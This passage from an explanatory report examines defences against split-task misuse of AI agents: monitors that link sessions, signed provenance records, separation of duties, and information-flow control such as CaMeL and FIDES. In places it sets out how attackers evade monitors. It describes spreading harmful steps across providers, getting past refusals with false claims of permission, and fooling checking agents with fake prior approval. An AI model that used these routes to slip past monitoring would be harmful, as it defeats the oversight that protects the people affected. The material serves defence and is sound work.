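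The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which the red team split a task within one conversation. It also caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which the team tried to mislead the second model with false evidence. Unexpectedly, it caught conventional attempts to get past safeguards more often as those attempts accumulated. The red team tended to reuse variations of one approach, so changing accounts didn't hide the resemblance. More activity within a single conversation improved detection only up to a point.

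Brown and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem. An attacker who works hard to disguise the steps can still complete part of a task, and the exercise involved only six people, though they knew the monitor well.

### A million innocent conversations

On a large service, even a false positive rate of 1.47% leads to many wrongful refusals, with 14,700 for every million innocent conversations. The number of attacks the monitor stops in exchange depends on how common attacks are. The next table assumes that each campaign has ten harmful conversations and that the monitor's rates stay the same at every level of traffic.

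| Innocent conversations per harmful one | Campaigns per million innocent conversations | Campaigns caught | Innocent refusals per campaign caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 658 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 6.6 | about 2,200 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.66 | about 22,300 |

The standard monitor would refuse the same number of innocent conversations and catch 550 campaigns in the first row. Catching 108 more campaigns without any extra false alarms is a real improvement, but it doesn't change the scale of the problem when attacks are rare.

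Suppose a provider accepted no more than ten mistaken refusals for each campaign caught. In the middle row, the false positive rate would have to be below about 0.0066%, more than 200 times lower than the monitor achieved. An experiment of this size could barely measure such a rate. In the example Brown and colleagues give, with 27,200 innocent conversations and 272 harmful ones, a rate of 0.0066% would produce fewer than two false alarms.

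False alarms build up for regular users as they do for long projects. At an average rate of 1.47%, and with independent errors, a user would have a 52% chance of at least one refusal over 50 innocent conversations. In practice the errors probably cluster, because the people most at risk of false alarms do similar work every day. The same average could mean a rate of 0.5% for 98% of conversations and 49% for the other 2%. If that 2% came mostly from security engineers, the monitor would be nearly useless to them despite the low average.

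A provider could investigate instead of refusing automatically, but careful investigation takes a lot of computing power and staff time. OpenAI monitors its own training and test runs of advanced models that use tools, and estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models themselves. An alarm pages its safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At half an hour each, 14,700 alarms would take 7,350 hours of staff time. That level of attention is practical for a company's own experiments, where alarms should be few, but not for all its customers.

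False positives would do less harm if the response to an alarm were milder. The service might delay one action and ask for confirmation, or limit what an agent can reach until someone has reviewed the case. The survey company could hold the web page for an hour, which would hardly matter if the project were harmless.

### Privacy and mistaken links

Linking sessions requires keeping information about them. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a surveillance mechanism, and cross-session monitors extend that surveillance from what a person is doing now to what they did last month. Catching an attack that takes six weeks requires six weeks of records on every user, because the monitor can't yet distinguish innocent users from attackers.

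Some designs need to store less information than others. Magnet could keep only its row of ones and zeros after each session, though even this might reveal what someone has been working on. The clustering monitor keeps passages from suspicious conversations and shows them to a second model alongside passages from other people's conversations. It therefore stores text from the conversations most likely to be sensitive, some of which will be innocent. A provider could limit the harm with short retention periods and strict rules on who may read the stored text, but shorter retention makes slow attacks harder to find.

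Similarity is also weak evidence that two people are working together. Thirty students on a security course might all ask for help with the same exercise. Their requests would fall into one cluster, their moderate scores would add up, and the second model would find the same kind of activity in many separate accounts, which its instructions treat as strong evidence of misuse. Removing exact duplicates wouldn't help, because each student would word the request differently.

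Links based on identity can be wrong for other reasons. An office may share an internet address, and several employees may share a payment card. If a thief uses someone's account, as in the logs that OALABS recovered, the monitor attributes the thief's work to the account's owner. Banning every linked account would punish people who had no part in the attack. These links are better used to decide what to investigate than whom to ban, at least until there is firmer evidence, such as provenance records showing that one session used another's output.

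Pramod and colleagues tested transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Most of the models they used as monitors still flagged between 28% and 48% of these transcripts. The researchers count these flags as errors because the agent did nothing wrong. For a monitor that follows users over time, however, a refused request may be useful evidence, since the person might try again in another session. The request could also come from a student who asked an awkward question once, so someone has to decide how long it should count against the user.

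### Attackers who use several providers

Even a complete record of one provider's traffic misses the steps an attacker carries out with other companies' models. If a harm has six components and a monitor flags any user who has collected three, an attacker who obtains two from each of three providers is never flagged. Lowering the threshold to two would catch this attacker, but it would also flag many innocent people who need two of the same components.

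Isak and Dressman expect that sending each step to the model least likely to object would make attacks more successful, but they didn't test this. Their experiments kept all the steps of each attack within one model family, and Brown and colleagues' monitor covers the subagents of a single service. Both sets of results therefore describe attacks whose steps are all visible to the defender.

Providers could pool their records to connect some of the steps spread across their services, but this would greatly reduce users' privacy. A shared system would have to compare the requests of people who had never agreed to let one company read what they sent to another, and a person wrongly flagged on one service could be flagged on others too. Sharing only details of confirmed attackers, such as payment cards or network addresses, would be much less intrusive, but it would come too late to stop the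 first attack and wouldn't detect steps run on the attacker's own computer.

The organisation whose systems the agents use is better placed than model providers to tell which steps belong together. If agents from three different companies export an employer's survey answers, export its staff list and publish the two combined, no model provider has a record of all the steps. The employer still has the tickets, the database records and the web page.

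## Provenance and authority

To use those records, the employer has to know who ordered each step and whether that person had the right to order it. Provenance is the record of where a request, a piece of data or a file came from and what people and agents did to it. Authority is the right of a person or agent to order a given action on a given resource. One can write it as a relation A(*p*, *a*, *r*, *t*), which is true if *p* may order action *a* on resource *r* at time *t*.

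A complete record can't make A true, and a missing record can't make it false. Exports of the staff list show all four combinations:

| | Permission | No permission |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | A personnel officer exports the list through a ticket | An intruder does the same with the officer's stolen password |
| No record | The officer copies the list to a shared folder by hand | A contractor takes the list from an old backup |

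The two exports in the top row leave identical records until somebody reports the stolen password. The two in the bottom row leave no records, so an investigator who found the list in the wrong place couldn't tell whether the officer had taken a shortcut or the contractor had stolen it.

### Who could approve the survey join

Suppose a facilities analyst opened all three survey tickets in both the harmful project and its harmless twin. The head of personnel owns the survey answers and the payroll manager owns the staff list, meaning each decides who may use that table and for what. The analyst was allowed to open tickets, and the agents had the access they needed, but neither owner had agreed to joining the two tables.

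Even an owner's authority has limits. If the company promised the respondents anonymity, the head of personnel can't properly approve a page that names them, because only the respondents can release the company from that promise. In the harmless twin, the respondents agreed to be named from the start, so the same manager's approval would be valid.

A full record of the third step would make this visible:

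| | Harmful project | Harmless twin |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Facilities analyst | Facilities analyst |
| Parent task | Survey of working conditions | Survey of ideas for the offices |
| Inputs | Staff list; answers given under a promise of anonymity | Staff list; answers given with consent to be named |
| Tool | Database query, website publisher | Database query, website publisher |
| Output | Joined table, web page | Joined table, web page |
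| Approver | None yet | None yet |

These records differ even though the tickets were identical. If the company holds every page that names staff until the data's owners approve it, both projects will stop at the same point. The head of personnel can then read the two survey invitations, refuse one page and release the other.

This works only if somebody attached the invitation to the answers when the survey closed. An investigator might struggle to reconstruct the link a year later.

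### What a usable record holds

The six fields in that table are a reasonable minimum for any step. The requester should be the person who started the chain of work, because investigators learn very little from the name of the last agent to pass on a ticket. The parent task connects a ticket to the job it came from. The inputs and the output should identify exact file versions, so that investigators can match the file one session produced with the file another session read.

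Those matches also make it much easier to decide which steps belong together. An investigator can start from the web page and trace its inputs back to the two exports, regardless of who filed the tickets, instead of searching millions of possible sets of tickets. But files that pass between sessions often lose the record of who wrote them and why, as Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-Fractured Decomposition Attacks on Tool-Using LLM Agents*.

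Zeng, Gao and colleagues point out in *TrajMark* (2026) that an agent can produce the same patch (a set of changes to a program) in very different ways. A signature on the patch therefore doesn't authenticate the work behind it, and the patch can't replace a record of that work.

A record also needs protection against later changes, which is what signing provides:

1. The software that runs the agent's tools writes the record.
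2. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the record.
3. It signs the hash with a private key that only this software holds.
4. Anyone with the matching public key can recompute the hash and check the signature.

If the analyst later changed "none yet" to "head of personnel" in the approver field, the hash would no longer match and the check would fail. The check can't detect a deleted record, because a missing record has no signature to check. To make gaps visible, each record can include the hash of the one before it. Someone could still delete the newest records without leaving a gap, so another department should keep a copy of the latest hash.

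An agent with access to the signing key could sign a false record of its own work. TrajMark hides a mark in an agent's choice of file-reading actions. It uses the same secret key to make and check the mark, so anyone who can check a mark can also forge one. Zeng and colleagues designed TrajMark for published action logs that carry no signatures, and they recommend signed logs wherever a trusted system can produce them.

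Signing a false record also doesn't make it true. Li, Chen and Li (2026), in *Protecting Shared Agent Workflows from Invalidation Attacks*, studied a shared library of workflows that agents download and follow. Each workflow came with signed records of earlier runs. The downloading agent checked the signatures, then used a language model to judge whether the workflow matched the runs. This detected about 80% of attacks. The researchers assumed that nobody could forge a signature or steal a key, so the misses arose elsewhere, for example in the language model's judgment. They also assumed that most agents were honest, because a compromised agent can validly sign a corrupted run.

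### Build records in ordinary software

Software companies already use signed provenance for the programs they publish. A user who downloads a package normally can't tell whether it came from the public source code or was tampered with on the way. Buildkite, which sells software for automated pipelines, defines an attestation as signed, machine-readable data about a particular piece of software. A provenance attestation helps users check a package's origin by describing how, where and by whom it was produced, and what went into it.

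SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a public specification for such records. SLSA's *Build* track has four levels:

| Level | What it requires | What it mainly guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the package was built | Mistakes and poor documentation |
| 2 | A signed record from a hosted build platform | Tampering after the build |
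| 3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build |

SLSA recommends attestations from in-toto, an older and broader framework. In in-toto, a project's owner can sign a plan that lists the expected steps and the people or systems allowed to perform each one. A verifier compares the signed record of every step with this plan, so a correctly signed step still fails if the plan doesn't authorize the person or system that performed it. The in-toto maintainers, writing on SLSA's blog, stress that the framework also supports checks using other kinds of attestation. A company could demand a signed test result and a signed review before releasing a program.

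Two attacks in 2026 showed how far a build record can be trusted. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* (2026) reports that on 11 May attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of tools for building websites. They went out through TanStack's own release pipeline and carried valid SLSA provenance. SLSA (2026) later explained that the build platform had recorded the build accurately, but the attackers' code was running inside it.

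The platform in the TanStack attack had not provided the isolation that Level 3 requires, so the attack's success doesn't mean the attackers defeated Level 3. Under Level 3, a build must not be able to plant false entries in a cache (a store of reusable files) that another build uses, reach the platform's secrets, or influence later builds. The TanStack attack broke all three rules.

The other attack, in June, began with a Red Hat employee's compromised GitHub account. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted at least 32 affected packages, with about 80,000 combined weekly downloads. The attacker used the account to add malicious code without code review, and the pipeline then built and signed it correctly. The malicious code was therefore already in the source before the build began. Version 1.2 of SLSA has a separate Source Track for the history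 of the code and the controls on changing it.

A company could use the same structure for agents, with the platform that runs them acting as the build platform. The fit isn't perfect, because a build is supposed to have a short list of declared inputs, whereas an agent's output may depend on every page, ticket and file it has read. A complete list for one long session could include thousands of items, most of which would not affect the result.

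### MATRIX and its failed test

In *Correct Is Not Governed*, Salas (2026) describes MATRIX, a system that ties an agent's actions to evidence and approvals. A language model reads documents and proposes actions. Ordinary software around it keeps a log that nobody can overwrite and applies fixed rules about what may happen next. The log links each decision to the policies and facts behind it, each task to the evidence that an agent finished it, and each piece of work to whatever would make it out of date.

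Salas tested the links separately in small, invented office tasks, mostly using Microsoft's Phi-4, a small model. In one test, the model had to choose an action after searching a set of company records that included drafts and expired exemptions. An ordinary search-and-answer system chose the expected action in all 15 runs, but in six of them it cited records that had no force. The best version of MATRIX also chose the expected action every time and cited no such records, but it made 20% more calls to the model. A version that applied the full procedure to every case, including trivial ones, relied on an irrelevant exemption in two runs because the software accurately recorded a mistake the model had made.

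In another test, an agent reported that it had completed six tasks for taking on a new supplier, although one lacked the required evidence. The comparison system accepted the report and closed the job in all three runs, while MATRIX kept the task open. When Salas allowed a second attempt, MATRIX requested the missing evidence, checked it and closed the job, leaving the failed attempt in the log. After a change in privacy policy, MATRIX repeated only the affected task, for a total of 3 repetitions over three runs. The comparison system repeated all the tasks, for a total of 18.

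MATRIX can also stop a decision when a required type of document is missing. In 12 runs on Salas's own cases with a document missing, Phi-4 never requested help on its own, and MATRIX forced it to every time. In the 120 runs with complete documents, MATRIX never stopped the work by mistake.

The rule then failed on cases that Salas hadn't written. Separate model sessions, with no access to the rule, prepared 30 sets of case documents, and other model sessions judged whether each set was complete. MATRIX blocked all 23 incomplete sets and all seven complete ones, so its true positive and false positive rates were both 100%, as they would be for a system that blocks everything. Its overall accuracy was 77% only because 23 of the 30 sets were incomplete.

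MATRIX blocked all seven complete sets, which is unlikely to be bad luck even in such a small sample. If its true false positive rate were 65% and the errors were independent, this would happen only about 5% of the time. Salas then tried to repair the rule and tested the revised version on 40 sets. It still blocked all 20 incomplete sets and 17 of the 20 complete ones.

The failure matters for anyone who wants to solve the survey problem with a rule. A rule that "no page may name staff without signed consent from each person" would stop the harmful survey, but it would also stop the office phone book. The rule has to reflect how the company works, and software can't supply that knowledge, even if it enforces the rule flawlessly. MATRIX's successes show that a company can keep the records this section describes, but not that it would catch an attack, since Salas tested none, or that real offices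 would tolerate the interruptions. Models also judged completeness, and people might have set a different standard.

### The confused deputy

A record can show which account performed an action, but an account may be acting for somebody else. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives a nearly true example from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its customers shared a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Tymshare let the compiler write to a protected folder because it kept statistics there. Customers could name a file to receive debugging notes.

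The same folder held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the place for the notes. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write in that folder, found that it could, and let it overwrite the file. The customer had no right to change the billing records, but the operating system didn't check the customer's permissions.

Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the customer's, and no way to keep them apart. A list of forbidden files would have been a poor fix because someone would have had to update it whenever a new file appeared in the folder. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two.

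Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a resource and give the holder the right to use it. The compiler would have one for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the debugging notes. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not get the compiler to use that file just by naming it.

Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that AI agents will create confusable deputies at a superhuman rate, and recommends the same remedy. The survey agents could easily be an example. Companies often run agents under a shared service account with broad access. If the facilities analyst isn't allowed to read the staff list but the service account is, the analyst can get the list by filing a ticket. The access check passes because the system checks the agent's rights, when it should check the analyst's.

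### Passing on only the rights a task needs

Cooperation requires people and programs to share rights, and every shared right can spread further than its owner wanted. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, argue that a system of access control should be judged on both counts. For agents, this suggests a simple rule for delegation. Let *R*(user) be the rights of the person who asked for the work, *R*(orchestrator) the rights of the orchestrator, and *N* the rights that the task needs. The rights of the sub-agent should then satisfy

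*R*(sub-agent) ⊆ *R*(user) ∩ *R*(orchestrator) ∩ *N*

A sub-agent gets a right only if all three sets contain it. Suppose the analyst may read survey answers and draft web pages, while the orchestrator's account may also read the staff list and publish pages. The three tickets, taken as one job, need all four rights. The sub-agents receive only the rights to read the answers and draft pages, so the work stops at the staff list. The company can tell from the two missing rights that it needs to ask the payroll manager and whoever runs the website.

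Leaving the user out of the formula would recreate Hardy's problem, because the orchestrator could then pass on rights that the analyst never had. The rule also has to cover copies, because if an earlier agent has saved the staff list in a shared folder, the next agent can read the copy without any right to the original.

Careful delegation does little to stop an analyst who is authorized to read both tables. Each agent gets only the access its ticket requires, but the three tickets together still produce the page. Because each step of a split task needs very little access, someone can complete the whole task in such a system without breaking a rule.

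### Separation of duties

Another old control, separation of duties, requires more than one person to complete a sensitive task. David Clark and David Wilson made it one of the foundations of their security model in 1987, arguing that businesses care at least as much about preventing fraud and error in their data as about secrecy. In a purchasing department, for example, different people might order goods, confirm that they arrived and authorise payment, so an employee would need an accomplice to get a false invoice paid.

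Companies separate duties in different ways. They can fix the roles in advance, so that a buyer never authorises payments, or allow the same employee to do both jobs but never for the same purchase. The second approach is more flexible but requires the system to record who did what, which provenance can provide. Nash and Poland, two security consultants who replied to Clark and Wilson, described a widely used product for protecting financial transactions that separated duties sensibly but still failed Clark and Wilson's rules. It is safer to ask whether a control prevents the fraud in question than whether it fits a particular model.

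Separation of duties protects a company because a dishonest employee has to persuade a second person to take part, but in a split task the second person takes part without knowing it. When three people each handle one survey ticket, the separation helps hide the harm from all of them. At least one of the people whose agreement the company requires must therefore see the whole result.

If one analyst can instruct both the agent that writes a change and the agent that approves it, the analyst controls both duties, so two agents don't automatically count as two people. Buildkite defines two-person review as at least two individuals reviewing a change and verifiably signing off on it. For agents, the equivalent would be approvals that trace back to two different people.

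### A claim of permission in a prompt

The attackers in the recovered logs often got past refusals by claiming they had permission. Models accept such claims so readily partly because they have nothing to check them against. An intruder can write the same sentence as a penetration tester with a signed contract, and a model that sees only the conversation can't look up the contract.

A user's claim to have permission is weak evidence because attackers can make it as easily as honest users. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and 90% of honest users and 90% of attackers say they have permission. Among the requests that include the claim, one in 1,000 is still harmful. A checked approval is much more useful. If 90% of honest users have one and only 5% of attackers do, the harmful share falls to about one in 18,000 among requests with an approval and rises to about one in 106 among the rest.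 A missing approval is therefore a reason to ask a question, though nearly all requests without one are innocent.

Checking an approval means looking outside the prompt. If a ticket contains an approval number, the tool that publishes pages could look it up in the company's approval system before acting. It would need to confirm several things:

- The approver owns the data or acts for its owner.
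- The approver and the requester are different people.
- The approval covers this action on this data, and hasn't expired.
- The hash of the page matches the hash of the version the approver saw.

The last check prevents someone from getting approval for a harmless table and then adding the names. None of these checks depends on how convincing the ticket sounds. The tool should perform them itself, because an agent that can decide whether the approval counts can be talked out of checking it. *They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act* (Sidot, 2026) reports a security vendor's test of a single scenario, in which a false claim of prior approval led checking agents in a release pipeline to pass harmful code.

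Model providers are less able than employers to check whether a task is authorized. An employer can connect its agents to its own approval system, but a provider usually has no list of who owns the systems its customers want to test. It could ask customers to prove that they control a target, for example by placing a code on the website. That works for people who test their own systems, but less well for a consultant whose client is slow to reply.

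### Stolen accounts and honest credentials

Most of these checks identify an account, which an attacker can steal. After the Red Hat employee lost control of the GitHub account, the attacker's changes appeared under the employee's name. The attacker also made the pipeline request identity tokens, which are short-lived proofs of who is publishing a package. Short lifetimes are meant to make stolen tokens less useful, but they don't help much if the attacker can make the system issue new ones.

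A second approver helps because the thief then needs two accounts. In the Red Hat case, the company had code review, but the attacker could bypass it. The website or pipeline has to refuse any change that lacks the second approval, whoever submits it. Good provenance still helps after a theft, because investigators can trace the stolen account's outputs to every file and package that depends on them.

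An insider with real permission is harder to stop. Suppose the head of personnel wants to know who criticised her in the survey. She owns the answers, can get the staff list for many legitimate reasons, and doesn't need to publish anything. She could ask an agent to join the answers to the staff list in a private folder. Every identity check would pass, the record would be complete and accurate, and the harm would be done as soon as she read the file.

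Separation of duties could prevent this if the company required, say, a staff representative to approve any attempt to attach names to anonymous answers. It would fail if she and the representative colluded. It would be safer to collect no details that could link answers to names, but the company has to decide that before the survey. Otherwise it depends on the record to deter her, and on someone else to read it.

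### Approvals given by habit

An approval is also worth little if the approver didn't read the request. If careful review takes four minutes, 120 requests fill an eight-hour day. An approver with other work will start to skim, and skimming usually does no visible harm because nearly every request is innocent. The signed record doesn't show how long the approver spent on the request.

Adding approvers helps less than it seems. Suppose each of two approvers would notice half of the harmful requests. If they review requests independently, at least one of them would notice 75%. If the second simply agrees with the first, the figure stays at 50%, and it may fall if each relies on the other to be careful.

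Rules that block too much make this worse. If a company installed the MATRIX rule that stopped all seven complete sets of documents, its staff would quickly learn that a block means nothing and override it without looking. An approval system should therefore ask rarely and show the approver what the request would produce. It is easy to approve "Allow agent 3 to run a database query?" without thinking, but much harder to miss the problem in a preview of the web page that shows employees' names beside their complaints.

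### Permitted steps and a combination nobody approved

The survey tickets can pass every check described so far. Suppose the head of personnel approves exporting the answers for a report, the payroll manager approves exporting the staff list for a seating plan, and the website's editor approves a new page of survey results. All three are honest and read what they approved, and the record of each step is complete, but nobody was asked to approve putting names beside answers.

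Permission for action *a* and permission for action *b* don't imply permission to combine them. Access systems usually behave as though they did, because they check *a* and *b* separately and have no entry for the combination. A company can't write all those entries in advance. Just 40 tables form 780 possible pairs and 9,880 sets of three, and most of these are harmless.

A more practical rule is to ask for approval when someone actually combines datasets. Provenance allows this because the record of a joined table lists its inputs and the purpose for which each owner released them. If the payroll manager released the staff list for a seating plan and it appears on a page of survey results, that is a reason to stop. The company can then ask both owners about the finished page and hold it until they answer, without having to judge whether the analyst meant any harm.

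The number of innocent projects the rule would interrupt depends on how precisely people describe their purposes. "Seating plan" is easy to check, but "analysis" covers almost anything. The rule is also weaker in a company where personnel owns both tables, because one busy manager answers for both and may approve the page without remembering what the invitation promised three months earlier. The promise needs to stay attached to the answers as a label that the next tool can read, even after an agent has copied them into another file.

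## Data class and tool activity

A label on the survey answers protects the respondents only if it stays with the data through every copy and the tools that handle the data check it. Computer scientists have worked on this since the 1970s under the name information-flow control. Ordinary access control decides who may open a file, while information-flow control also limits where the contents may go afterwards, however many programs or agents handle them.

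### How labels combine

The standard model comes from Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Every piece of data has a class, such as "public", "internal" or "confidential". A flow relation, written A → B, means data in class A may move to a place of class B. A combining operation, written A ⊕ B, gives the class of anything computed from data in both. This class is the join of A and B, the lowest class that both may flow into. On a simple scale, the join is the higher of the two, so a report that draws on internal and confidential files is confidential.

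Classes can be ordered without forming a single scale. In one of Denning's examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records. Medical data don't rank above or below financial data, and a document that uses both belongs to the class {medical, financial} and may flow only to places cleared for both. An ordering like this, in which any two classes have a join, is a lattice.

Before an agent writes a result to a place of class *b*, the system checks that

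*a*₁ ⊕ *a*₂ ⊕ … ⊕ *a*ₙ → *b*

where the *a*'s are the classes of the inputs, and blocks the write if this is false. Denning's flow relation is transitive, so a sequence of steps is secure whenever each step is. Nobody can get a confidential table onto a public page by moving it in ten small stages. This makes labels unusually well suited to split tasks, because most checks on single steps offer no such assurance about the whole.

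The assurance covers only the harms that the labels describe. Suppose the survey company labels both tables "internal", so any employee may read them. Both labels are sensible, since the answers contain no names and the staff list contains little that isn't in the office phone book.

| Step | Label of the result | Destination | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export the answers | Internal | Shared folder (internal) | Passes |
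| Export the staff list | Internal | Shared folder (internal) | Passes |
| Join the tables | Internal ⊕ internal = internal | Shared folder (internal) | Passes |
| Publish the page | Internal | Website (internal) | Passes |

The joined table is far more sensitive than either input, but it has the same label. Security researchers call this the aggregation problem, and choosing different classes doesn't remove it. In a lattice, A ⊕ B → C holds exactly when A → C and B → C both hold. A website allowed to show each table separately is therefore also allowed to show anything made from the two together.

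Denning also assumed that the class of a result doesn't depend on how a program combines the inputs, so the result has the same class whether the program prints the two tables on separate pages or matches them row by row. She pointed out that extra processes could imitate a rule that does depend on the operation, but somebody would have to foresee the operation and set up the process.

The company could label the anonymous answers "confidential" instead. That would block the harmful page, and it would let the harmless twin through if the answers there stayed "internal". But the company could then not show its staff the anonymous results, which may be why it ran the survey.

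### Counting the people a join exposes

The join reveals more when fewer employees share each combination of department, site and start year. A hypothetical company with 400 employees, eight departments, five sites and ten start years has 8 × 5 × 10 = 400 possible combinations. If employees are spread over these evenly and at random, the chance that none of the other 399 shares a given employee's combination is (399/400)³⁹⁹, or about 37%. About 147 of the 400 employees would therefore have a combination that no one else shares.

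| Employees with the same combination | Expected number of employees |
|---|---|
| 1 | 147 |
| 2 | 147 |
| 3 | 74 |
| 4 or more | 32 |

If everyone answered the survey, the page would show the whole company what the first 147 wrote. It would also expose the answers of the 147 in pairs, but only to one colleague each, because anyone who recognises their own answers knows that the other set belongs to the other person in the pair.

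Identifying someone takes a combination of columns. A department has about 50 people, and a department at one site has about ten, so almost nobody can be singled out until the start year is added. Leaving the start year out of the exports would prevent most of the harm, though if all ten people in a group made the same complaint, the exports would still reveal what each of them complained about.

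For 400 combinations, an even spread gives the highest expected number of people who are alone, so a real company would probably have fewer. Suppose 300 of the employees work at the head office and the other 100 are spread over the four smaller sites. About seven people at the head office would be alone, compared with about 73 at the smaller sites. The company average would be 20%, even though nearly three-quarters of the people at the smaller sites had lost their anonymity.

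The right class for the joined table thus depends on how many people are in each group, which neither label records. A database tool could count them during the join and hold any table that describes groups of fewer than, say, five people. This check takes little compute and doesn't require guessing anyone's motives. It would also hold the table in the harmless version of the task, so someone would have to read the survey invitation to tell the two versions apart.

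### Limits that depend on what someone has already read

Another approach is to stop the same person from getting both tables. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalised a rule that financial firms already used for their analysts. Under that rule, an analyst who knows one oil company's secret plans may not advise its rival.

Their model sorts files into datasets, one per client company, and groups the datasets of competitors into conflict classes. A new analyst may open any file, but after that may open only files from datasets they have already used or from conflict classes in which they have read nothing. An analyst who has read Oil Company A's files can still open a bank's files but not Oil Company B's, and one who started with B can't open A's. The system therefore has to record who has read what, which a fixed label on a file can't show.

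Brewer and Nash argued that a model based only on fixed labels and clearances couldn't represent this policy. If an analyst falls ill, for instance, a manager using such a model can't tell whether a colleague has already read a competitor's files and so mustn't take over the work. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, later proposed enforcing the policy with a lattice.

The survey company could put the anonymous answers and the staff list in one conflict class. Once an agent had exported the answers for the facilities analyst, no agent working for that analyst could export the staff list. The restriction has to be tied to the person. Brewer and Nash warn that if the system treated each program run by a user as a separate reader, the user could open both datasets by using two programs. This mistake is easy to make with agents, because each new session starts with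 an empty context and looks like a new reader.

Two people can also get around the wall if one copies restricted information to a place where the other can read it. Suppose one analyst may read the files of Oil Company A and a bank, and another may read those of Oil Company B and the same bank. If the first copies A's plans into the bank's folder, the second can read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore add a rule that nobody may write to one dataset while able to read undisguised information from another. In the survey example, this would stop one employee's agent from leaving the answers where another employee's agent could join them to the staff list.

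The policy can leave too few people allowed to do the work. If a conflict class contains five companies, the firm needs at least five analysts to serve them all. In the survey company, nearly every employee has looked somebody up in the staff list, so a strict wall would keep nearly everyone away from the survey results. The company would have to apply the wall only to bulk exports, or only to agents.

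Brewer and Nash also let disguised information move freely, provided there is enough of it to prevent anyone from working out whose it is. They assume this is possible and leave the problem of inference aside. The survey answers have no names, but they don't disguise the 147 people whose combination is unique. A company that exempted the answers because they have no names would remove a wall it needed.

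### CaMeL and FIDES

In 2025, researchers published CaMeL and FIDES, two systems that use information-flow control to defend agents against prompt injections. Both use Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern, in which one language model plans the work and chooses the tool calls. Untrusted text from the tools goes into variables whose contents this model can't read. A second model, which has no tools, reads the contents and does jobs such as writing a summary.

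In CaMeL, the planning model writes a short program and an interpreter runs it. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, the interpreter labels every value with its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the call, its arguments and these labels, then allows or denies the call. Text hidden in an email can influence which of the program's branches runs, but it can't add an action that the planning model didn't write.

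*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives every value two labels. One records whether the value is trustworthy, and the other records who may read it. A result is trustworthy only if all its inputs are, and only people allowed to read every input may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. FIDES can refuse to send a message unless every recipient is allowed to read its contents.

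The planning model in FIDES may also open a variable, but the conversation then takes on the variable's labels, which can rule out later actions. Alternatively, the second model can answer a fixed question about the contents, such as whether an email requests a meeting. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, so a policy can reasonably allow it.

Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can prevent explicit flows, in which data move directly from one place to another, but it doesn't prevent implicit flows, in which somebody learns a secret from what the agent chose to do. Denning described implicit flows in 1976 with the one-line program "if *a* = 0, set *b* to 0". If *b* starts at some other value, anyone who sees *b* at the end knows whether *a* was 0, even if the program never changed *b*. In the same way, an agent that books a meeting after reading a private email reveals something about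 the email. Costa and colleagues judged that blocking these flows too would make an agent nearly useless, because it could hardly act after reading anything confidential.

A more basic problem with split tasks is that these systems trust the user. That makes sense for defending against prompt injections, but a split task passes the trustworthiness check because its instructions come from the user.

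A common setting, used in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), makes this worse by letting a tool send data if *either* the order came from a trusted context *or* the recipients are allowed to read the data. The facilities analyst's direct order would satisfy the first condition, so it wouldn't matter who could read the page. A company worried about its own users should always require the check on readers.

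Even that check would pass the survey page if all employees may read both tables. The company would need a separate rule, for example one that blocks publication of anything derived from both "answers given anonymously" and "data that identify staff". CaMeL's record of sources contains the information needed to apply such a rule, but someone has to write the rule before the tickets arrive.

### The cost in completed tasks

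Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, which cover office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. The table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, labels checked | FIDES, labels checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
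| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Over all 97 tasks, that works out to a completion rate of about 82% for the ordinary agent, 41% for the same agent with the checks, and 52% for FIDES. Hiding data in variables recovered some of the completions lost to the checks, but FIDES still completed 30 percentage points fewer tasks than the ordinary agent. After Costa and colleagues corrected the benchmark's scoring by hand, no prompt injection counted as successful against an agent with the checks on.

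The policy blocks some of the lost tasks by design. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o mixed up the variables, and a better model helps with that. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

More recent figures for CaMeL show a similar pattern. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran five models on 112 professional tasks that an orchestrator divides among four specialists. Putting CaMeL around each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reported that CaMeL performed comparably to an unprotected agent on AgentDojo, so how much CaMeL reduces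 performance seems to depend heavily on the tasks.

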